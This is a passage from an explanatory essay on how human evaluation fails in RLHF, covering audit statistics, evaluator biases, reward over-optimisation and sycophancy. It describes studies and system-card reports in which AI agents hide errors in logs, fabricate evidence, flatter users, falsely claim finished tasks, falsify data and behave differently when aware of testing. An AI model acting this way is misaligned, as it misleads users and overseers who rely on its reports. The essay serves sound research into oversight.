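
R²(1/p − 1)

If R is 1 and the evaluators audit 1% of outputs, one output in a hundred gets a reward of 100 and the other 99 get nothing. The variance is 99, so the standard deviation is about ten times R. Averaging over many similar outputs reduces this noise. To estimate R with a standard error of 10%, the developer needs 9,900 outputs, of which people read about 99. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the developer needs 99,900 outputs, of which people read about 100. Lowering the audit rate therefore hardly changes the number of human verdicts, but the model has to write many more outputs.

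In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update is proportional to the reward, so a reward that is right on average produces updates that are right on average. If evaluators were perfect, having few evaluations would make training noisier and more expensive, but it wouldn't push the model in a wrong direction. Auditing 1% of a million outputs at half an hour each takes 5,000 hours, or 2.5 working years, compared with 250 years for auditing all of them. For 27-hour tasks, it takes 13.5 working years instead of 1,350. The same budget could also pay for much longer reviews of fewer outputs.

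This doesn't work with every training algorithm. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which undoes the correction. If people audit only one of 32 outputs, GRPO assigns it about 5.6 for any positive score, whether 0.1 or 10, so it would reinforce a mediocre report as strongly as an excellent one. A developer who relied on audits would have to leave out that division.

Audits can also correct a reward model instead of replacing it. Every output receives the reward model's score r, and an output audited with probability p also receives (R − r)/p if it is audited, where R is the true reward. The average is still R even if the reward model is bad, but the variance becomes (R − r)²(1/p − 1), so a less accurate model makes the result noisier. If r is 0.9 and R is 1, the variance at a 1% audit rate drops from 99 to 0.99.

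### Where random audits fall short

Noisy rewards slow learning, and extra outputs are expensive when each one is a long piece of work. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. At five times human speed, a task that takes a person 27 hours would still take an agent more than five. Running a hundred times as many attempts is affordable for short answers, but would be very expensive for tasks this long.

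Rare disasters are a harder problem for audits. Suppose one output in 100,000 contains a flaw that would cause serious harm. A million outputs then contain about ten, and a 1% audit has a 90% chance of missing all of them. In the other 10% of training runs, evaluators find at least one and the policy receives a penalty a hundred times the usual size. The penalty is correct on average across runs, but the developer trains the model only once or a few times and will most likely see no penalty at all.

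Evaluators can catch more of these flaws by auditing suspicious outputs more often. The average stays correct if the developer divides each score by that output's chance of being audited, provided every output with a nonzero reward has some chance of an audit. Adams and colleagues describe a model at Meta that predicts which code changes will cause incidents. In their example of its aim, flagging 10% of changes should catch 60% of the harmful ones, compared with 10% under random selection. The benefit of targeting audits this way depends on how accurate the predictions are.

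Systems with similar accuracy can differ a lot in how much human review they need. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records, where a policy determines which of an agent's answers go to a clinician. Two of the agents were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second needed 29.6%.

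For some outputs, no evaluator can supply the true score in time, even if only a few are audited. The transport department won't know what its electric buses cost over fifteen years until those years have passed. Auditing ten of these reports by waiting for the result would take very little labour, but the first complete score would arrive in the 2040s, long after the model had stopped being useful.

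## What evaluators cannot see and cannot judge

Random audits give the right reward on average only if the evaluators are right on average. Asking more people can make the majority less accurate if each person is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose 101 evaluators independently decide which of two bus reports is better. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

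Even if evaluators are right more often than not overall, a large panel of them can still get some kinds of comparison wrong. Suppose each evaluator is right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the comparisons, but only 25% of the time on the rest, where the worse report reads better. A single evaluator is then right 65% of the time. A panel of 101 that decides by majority vote gets nearly all the ordinary comparisons right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy is 80%, and a panel of 10,000 does no better.

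Evaluators can share errors like these because none of them can see an important fact, because the task exceeds their skill or time, or because something irrelevant sways them all.

### Hidden information

Someone who judges an AI agent's work usually sees the result and perhaps a log, but not everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. Let s be everything that happens in one run and G(s) its true value. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), which several different runs could have produced. From it the evaluator forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run s′ that might have taken place, and values what happened at

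G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum covers all possible runs. The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but with G_obs in place of G. Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore learns how good a run looks. Lang and colleagues note that real evaluators are less rational than this, so the model is optimistic.

In one example, an agent has to install CUDA, a package for computing on Nvidia chips, and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command to discard error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

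Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user doesn't find out. An evaluator who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a skipped installation or a hidden failure values it at −3. Hiding the error then scores 2 points higher than showing it, although it is really 1 point worse. A successful installation leaves the same log either way, so the agent loses nothing by always discarding errors. Showing errors scores higher only if the evaluator thinks the probability that an empty log means a hidden failure is above 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues ran this example with a simulated evaluator, and the agent stopped hiding errors exactly where their theory predicted.

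Deceptive inflation is a failure in which the learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and leads the evaluator to overestimate how good its runs are by more on average.

More suspicious evaluators cause a different problem. In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation leaves no message in the log. If the evaluator suspects that a missing message means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the policy gives up true value to reduce how much the evaluator underestimates it.

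They prove that if observations are deterministic and RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these failures. For any policy, how good it looks minus how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The policy that RLHF prefers looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it. It must therefore have higher average overestimation than the best policy, lower average underestimation, or both.

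The theorem doesn't quantify how much value is lost, and the experiments involved no people. An evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would get the average right, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. A developer who could model the evaluators' beliefs could correct some but not all of the errors. Adding evaluators doesn't help, because 101 people reading the same log all miss the same line. Likewise, everyone who judges the bus report sees only the battery price it includes, not the four less convenient prices that the agent found and left out.

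Real agents sometimes hide failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents that ran into obstacles gave unsupported results, replaced sources they couldn't get, or fabricated files.

### Tasks that are too hard to judge

Evaluators can also see everything they need and still be unable to judge it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 online participants questions about medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Without help, participants chose the right one 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they said they were doing more than guessing, they were right 60% of the time. The researchers had picked questions on which a language model was right three times out of four.

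If everyone had a 55% chance of being right on every question, a majority of 101 people would be right about 84% of the time, so these errors might be mostly random. Average accuracy can't show whether they are, because people could be right well over 50% of the time on some questions and well under 50% on others.

Lack of time can impair evaluators' judgment as much as lack of knowledge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, three minutes to judge a model's answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly fifteen minutes to read in full. The evaluators were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The task was within human ability, since other people had established the correct answers without a time limit.

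Wen and colleagues also had ten computer science and electronic engineering students judge AI-written programs. The students had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests, but they misjudged 31.3% of the programs. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the tests used to determine whether a program was correct averaged 34 per problem. These error rates are for the output of models before RLHF, and RLHF increased them.

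It is harder to measure how often experts are wrong, because their verdicts usually serve as the answer key. For example, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests proof-checking methods on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level mathematics. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof, and the key lists 24 errors in 13 of the proofs. The key omits any error that all of a proof's referees missed.

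Researchers can get around this by planting errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If one assessment in ten were wrong, an expert's approval would lower the chance of an error only from 10% to about 6.5%, and two-thirds of the experts' objections would be mistaken.

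Mathematicians who review AI-written proofs make mistakes in both directions as well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 human assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 along with computer-checked versions. None of the assessments confirmed an error in a main result. One reviewer had reported an apparent error after working from text extracted from a PDF, which had lost a bar over a symbol and so turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. On another proof, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and a second for major ones, because parts of the argument were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki also recall an earlier AI-written proof that seemed likely to be correct until experts criticised it.

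Reviewers of the same scientific paper notice very different things. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists assess the criticisms in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first reviewer's points. If all flaws were equally easy to find and reviewers worked independently, this would mean each reviewer finds about a quarter of them and three together find 59%. These estimates are rough, since some criticisms are wrong and reviewers often concentrate on their own specialities.

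More reviewers help when an editor can collect everyone's objections instead of counting votes. RLHF usually collects only the choice between two outputs, so when one evaluator in four notices a flaw, the majority can still choose the flawed output.

### Confidence, length and agreement

Shared biases are the clearest cause of systematic error. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some outputs assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each output contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked about 300 outputs themselves.

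| Tone of the output | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Authors found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive outputs had the most errors, but the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The table leaves out outputs where the model refused to answer. The authors weren't neutral, since they were testing their own hypothesis, but their judgments would have to be badly wrong for the true pattern to be the opposite.

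Other crowdworkers rated the outputs' overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the outputs seemed. This doesn't show that an assertive tone caused the higher ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. In a separate analysis of overall ratings, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did.

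They also found that people preferred longer outputs, up to the point where the outputs became repetitive. Length can be a reasonable sign of quality, since a longer answer may contain more useful detail, but it becomes a bias when evaluators choose a longer answer that is no better. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such verdicts in a public dataset from Anthropic. Their method estimates how much each verdict harms a reward model's predictions on a small, carefully chosen set of comparisons, such as ones where the shorter answer is better. People reviewed 100 of the verdicts it flagged and judged 47 to be wrong. The error rate in the whole dataset is probably much lower, because the method picks out the most suspicious verdicts.

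Evaluators may also reward an answer for agreeing with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers in terms of 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new comparisons. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of an answer being chosen, although truthfulness helped too.

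No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, a rise from 50% to 56% leads the best policy to make the favoured answer about 11 times more likely relative to its rival.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the bias directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and another that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, chose between them. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. They made mistakes because they couldn't tell which answer was true, not because they were flattered, since the beliefs were supposedly someone else's.

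The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on human verdicts, did worse. It preferred the agreeable answer to a bare correction 95% of the time and, on the hardest misconceptions, to a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Anthropic also trained it on AI judgements, so the human verdicts may not account for all of this preference.

Later work suggests that the bias in ordinary comparisons is smaller and more varied than these figures might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that, in three large sets of human comparisons, preferred answers are only somewhat more validating on average. Ties are common, and the largest differences often occur where agreeing with the user is appropriate. But people seem to like sycophantic models when they use them directly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises studies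 in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the models more.

### Overseers who trust too much and lose their skills

Evaluators who know that an AI system is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and in monitoring tasks have missed problems that an automated system failed to flag, and have followed its incorrect advice. Researchers have also found the bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who talked to the language model moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right.

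Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI also makes people worse at it over time. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. Similarly, when someone approves an AI agent's actions all day, most actions are fine, so careful checking rarely finds a problem and approval becomes a habit. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents, for instance, tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan.

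Developers may train the next model on overseers' approvals. If tired overseers approve anything with a fluent explanation, training rewards fluent explanations, and the next model's outputs become even easier to approve without checking.

This mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't measure how quickly evaluators' accuracy falls. Some of the evidence they cite is indirect, such as a study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for someone to assess, whereas an agent takes many steps faster than a person can follow. That difference makes adapting harder but doesn't show that people won't adapt. Companies could help settle the question by following one of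 the paper's proposals, which is to plant known errors in agents' work and track how many their overseers catch.

### Is judging easier than doing?

People can often judge work that they couldn't do themselves. A diner who can't cook can still tell that the soup is too salty. If this were true of work in general, people could evaluate AI systems far more capable than themselves, and most of the errors above would come from haste and carelessness.

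A filled-in Sudoku is the ideal case for an evaluator. A difficult one can take an hour to solve, but to check it you only need to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and that the digits printed in the puzzle haven't changed. A child can do this in a few minutes, however clever the solver was, because the rules cover everything that matters and any mistake shows up in a check of nine cells.

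One mistake can also make a long argument fail, and checking a single step may require as much understanding as writing it. If one step of a 200-step proof is wrong, a reader who has time to check only 150 steps, chosen at random, has a 25% chance of missing the error. Even if each step independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, a 200-step proof has only a 37% chance of being correct.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes one such proof, written by the paper's author. A reviewer suggested formalising it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The author spent months doing so, with AI agents doing most of the typing, and found a gap. The paper describes another proof that passed peer review and was published in a journal but still didn't gain acceptance.

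Judging is hardest when the evaluator has to confirm that something is absent. A program can pass a hundred tests and still have a security hole, though a single failed test is enough to prove that it has a bug. To confirm that the bus report leaves out nothing that would change the decision, an evaluator would have to repeat much of the research to find out what else was there.

Even if people find it easier to judge work than to do it, they may misjudge work by something more capable than they are. A chess amateur would find it easier to choose between two moves than to come up with a good one, but could easily choose wrongly between two moves suggested by grandmasters. Training needs evaluators who can judge the system's work well enough, which is a much higher standard than judging it better than they could do it themselves.

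A flaw is often much easier to confirm than to find. An evaluator might read a sixty-page report on electric buses twice without noticing that it uses a battery price from the wrong year, but could confirm the error in a minute if someone pointed to the page.

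## What happens when a model is trained to win human approval

A battery price from the wrong year does little harm if it appears in one bus report in a thousand. But if evaluators overrate reports with that error, training makes such reports more common. The damage depends on how strongly training optimizes for high scores and how large the evaluators' worst errors are.

### Picking the best of many outputs

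The simplest way to optimise for verdicts is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that

verdict = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With a perfect evaluator, the best of 1,000 bus reports would have an expected quality of about 3.2, or 3.2 standard deviations above the average report. With the errors, the winning report has an expected verdict of 4.6. Quality accounts for half the variance in verdicts, so on average it accounts for half of that 4.6, and the expected quality is about 2.3. For errors with variance s², it is

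3.24 / √(1 + s²)

With an error variance of 9, the developer can expect to see a verdict of 10.2 for the winner, whose expected quality is only about 1.0. Selection still improves quality, but by only a third of the possible amount.

Averaging the judgments of nine such evaluators would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.0 to 2.3 if their errors were random, but would not raise it at all if they all made the same errors.

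As long as the errors are normal and independent of quality, choosing from more reports never lowers the expected quality of the one chosen. With an error variance of 1, the highest-rated of a million reports has an expected quality of 3.4.

This changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose evaluators judge 999 reports in 1,000 perfectly and overrate the remaining one by anywhere from 10 to 1,000 points. An overrated report then beats every accurately rated one, though its quality is only average. Among 100 reports, there is a 90% chance that none is overrated, so the winner's expected quality is about 2.3. Among 1,000 reports, that chance falls to 37% and the expected quality to about 1.2. Among 10,000, at least one report is almost certainly overrated, and the winner's expected quality is practically zero.

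Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The proof assumes that errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), independent of quality, and much heavier-tailed than quality. Under these assumptions, as the score threshold rises, the average quality of outputs above it approaches the average quality of all outputs, because an extremely high score is nearly always due to an extreme error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

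A drift penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose one output in a million from the starting model has an error of at least 1,000 points. A policy that produces such outputs once in 200 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises its average reward by about 5. Its divergence from the starting model, which is the average log-ratio in the drift penalty, is about 0.04. If rewards followed a normal distribution with variance 1, raising the average by 5 would require a divergence of at least 12.5. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards have heavy tails, a policy can reach any average reward with a divergence as close to zero as one likes.

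Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. In that case, the best policy's quality grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided quality has no upper limit. They also looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. The rewards were roughly normally distributed on text from a language model, and a search for token sequences with extreme rewards found none high enough to cause this failure. The evidence from random tokens was ambiguous for one of the models. These results are reassuring about reward models of that time, but they concern the distribution of rewards, not errors. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice probably depend on quality, whereas their theorem for light-tailed errors assumes independence.

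### Over-optimisation curves

To measure when optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of every output. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human evaluators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked the gold score.

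The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and R is measured from the starting model's score. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the drift penalty.) In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β how quickly the gain wears off.

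For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 outputs corresponds to a d of about 2.4. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the zero points, according to the formulas, the policy is worse than the model it started from. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

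Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with them the gold score would always rise with the smaller model's score.

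Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is weak evidence that more capable policies don't over-optimise sooner, since only two sizes were compared. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

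Later work found the same pattern in training methods that adjust the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

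Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how the result depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly like

√(min(log M, K))

The reasoning resembles the example of the 1,000 bus reports. The comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and a policy can't do better on average than picking the best of the outputs it has information about. If quality is normally distributed, the expected quality of the best output grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of outputs.

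They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. It implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling the data again adds less than 3%. The formula also implies that K should grow in step with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify optimising by only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

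In one version of the experiment, Aouad and colleagues added random noise that flipped about a third of the labels, and the gain still followed much the same curve. They haven't tested the formula with human preferences. Like Gao and colleagues, they studied how a reward model departs from its labels when the source of those labels is either right by definition or wrong only at random. Both sets of curves therefore leave out the errors that human evaluators share.

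### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also trains models to exploit human evaluators. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The second model's programs counted as correct only if they passed all of a problem's tests.

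For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. The general one was trained on votes from LM Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), and the task-specific one on people's judgements, made without a time limit, of arguments about such passages. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. Passing those tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. The correlation for full correctness was only 0.49.

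The 35 readers and ten students from the previous section then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, with the same time limits of three minutes for readers and ten for students. They earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know which model had produced an output, and never saw the same question twice.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
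|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

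Evaluators tried at least as hard on the later outputs. They used the full three minutes for answers in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The later arguments were also less often self-contradictory. Wrong programs became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one example, the later program passed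 every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

Training a model to win approval can raise its approval rate without making its outputs more correct. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are correct and evaluators approve all of them. Ten have obvious flaws, which evaluators catch 90% of the time, and ten have subtle flaws, which they catch 10% of the time. Evaluators approve 80 + 1 + 9 = 90 outputs. If training replaces the obvious flaws with subtle ones, evaluators approve 80 + 18 = 98. Only 80 outputs are still correct, but evaluators now approve 90% of the flawed ones instead of 50%. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same to happen when developers optimise AI-written research for approval, with the remaining errors concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

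If training had removed only the obvious flaws, the outputs would have improved, but evaluators would have caught a smaller share of the flaws that remained. RLHF can therefore make a model much better overall, as it did for InstructGPT, even if the model also exploits weaknesses in human evaluation. This exploitation does the most harm where the model can obscure its errors more easily than avoid them, which is likely on tasks near the limit of its ability.

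Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF because the researchers chose a crude reward instead of human verdicts. The question-answering result with the general reward model is closest to ordinary practice. In that experiment, the policy misled people other than those whose votes had trained the reward model, which suggests that it had found weaknesses people share.

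The models were small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. Evaluators with an hour per answer would surely have caught more errors, but training needs too many judgments to allow that much time for each.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

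The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had earlier written in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval was therefore part of both the reward and the test, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both.

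This is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment, because several things changed at once and OpenAI hasn't published results for each change. But it shows that a leading developer can miss the problem even with far more data than any academic study has. People noticed within days because flattery is easy to recognise once someone looks for it, but a wrong battery price could go unnoticed for much longer.

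### False reports of finished work

An AI agent can also gain approval by saying that it has finished a task when it hasn't. If a programming task is impossible, the best output is a report that says so, but an evaluator who doesn't know the task is impossible may prefer a confident claim of success. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's models such a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deceptive actions by GPT-5.5 on its other tests of covert behaviour, so the 29% isn't a general rate of lying.

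Failures of this kind also occur outside one company's tests. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 language models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. It describes agents that concealed failures and took unrequested actions without reporting them.

In ordinary use, serious cases are much rarer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. That rate was higher than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's examples of such behavior included making up research results.

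OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, misbehaved less often in testing than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two on another set of 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of Astra's attempts and 0.135% of Sol's. It flagged milder misbehaviour, which typically includes overstating confidence or success, in 13.62% of Astra's attempts and 19.46% of Sol's. In a simulated research task set by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

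Some of the improvement may be due to Astra's awareness of being tested. Its written reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, so Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence of how well aligned the model is. OpenAI found a similar drop in serious flags, about 57%, on coding tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

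None of these figures shows that training on human approval caused the false reports. Developers also train coding agents on automatic tests, which models can game too, and OpenAI attributes much of GPT-5.6's misbehaviour to overeagerness to complete the task. One would expect false reports if finished work and a convincing claim of it earn the same reward, whether a person or a program assigns it.

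### Which errors the usual remedies repair

Developers commonly try to limit over-optimisation by collecting fresh labels during training, penalising drift from the starting model and stopping early. How well these methods work depends on whether the reward model predicts evaluators' judgements incorrectly or the judgements themselves are wrong.

Fresh labels work well against the reward model's mistakes, such as overrating invented quotations that evaluators would recognise and dislike. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their curve. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score is higher by

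β · d · log k

By the same formula, four rounds that each stop at the single-round peak would yield four times the gain of one round. This assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

The new labels in that calculation come from the gold model, which is right by definition. Human evaluators can be wrong about the new outputs as well as the original ones. When Wen and colleagues showed people the outputs of the trained question-answering models, people accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers. A reward model trained on those judgments would have learned to reward the misleading arguments more confidently.

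A drift penalty limits how far training can exploit either kind of error, but it doesn't correct them. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. At a given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score without measurably improving the gold score, though they caution that this may depend on training settings. In the bus report example, a penalty is like choosing from 100 reports instead of 1,000. With normal errors of variance 1, the chosen report's expected quality falls from 2.3 to 1.8 and its expected verdict from 4.6 to 3.5, so half of the expected verdict is still error.

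Stopping early can work very well when a few outputs are greatly overrated, because it leaves the policy little chance to find them. But the developer needs to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see when the gold score peaked. A developer who has only human verdicts can see only when approval peaks, which may be long after quality has started to fall. In all three of Wen and colleagues' settings, approval was still higher after training than before, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop.

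A small set of questions with known answers would help. If the developer of the bus-report system had 200 past questions whose true costs are now known, it could check every few hundred training steps whether the forecasts were improving, and stop training when they weren't. It could also use the known costs to find out which errors evaluators miss. This works only if the developer doesn't train on those questions or tune the system against them for too long, because the system would then be optimized for those questions too.

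Correcting errors that evaluators share requires information missing from their ordinary verdicts, such as the results of a full set of tests or of a longer check against the source documents. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good. The sycophancy tests can catch flattery in later models because OpenAI now knows to look for it.

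## Why human labels cannot show where they are wrong

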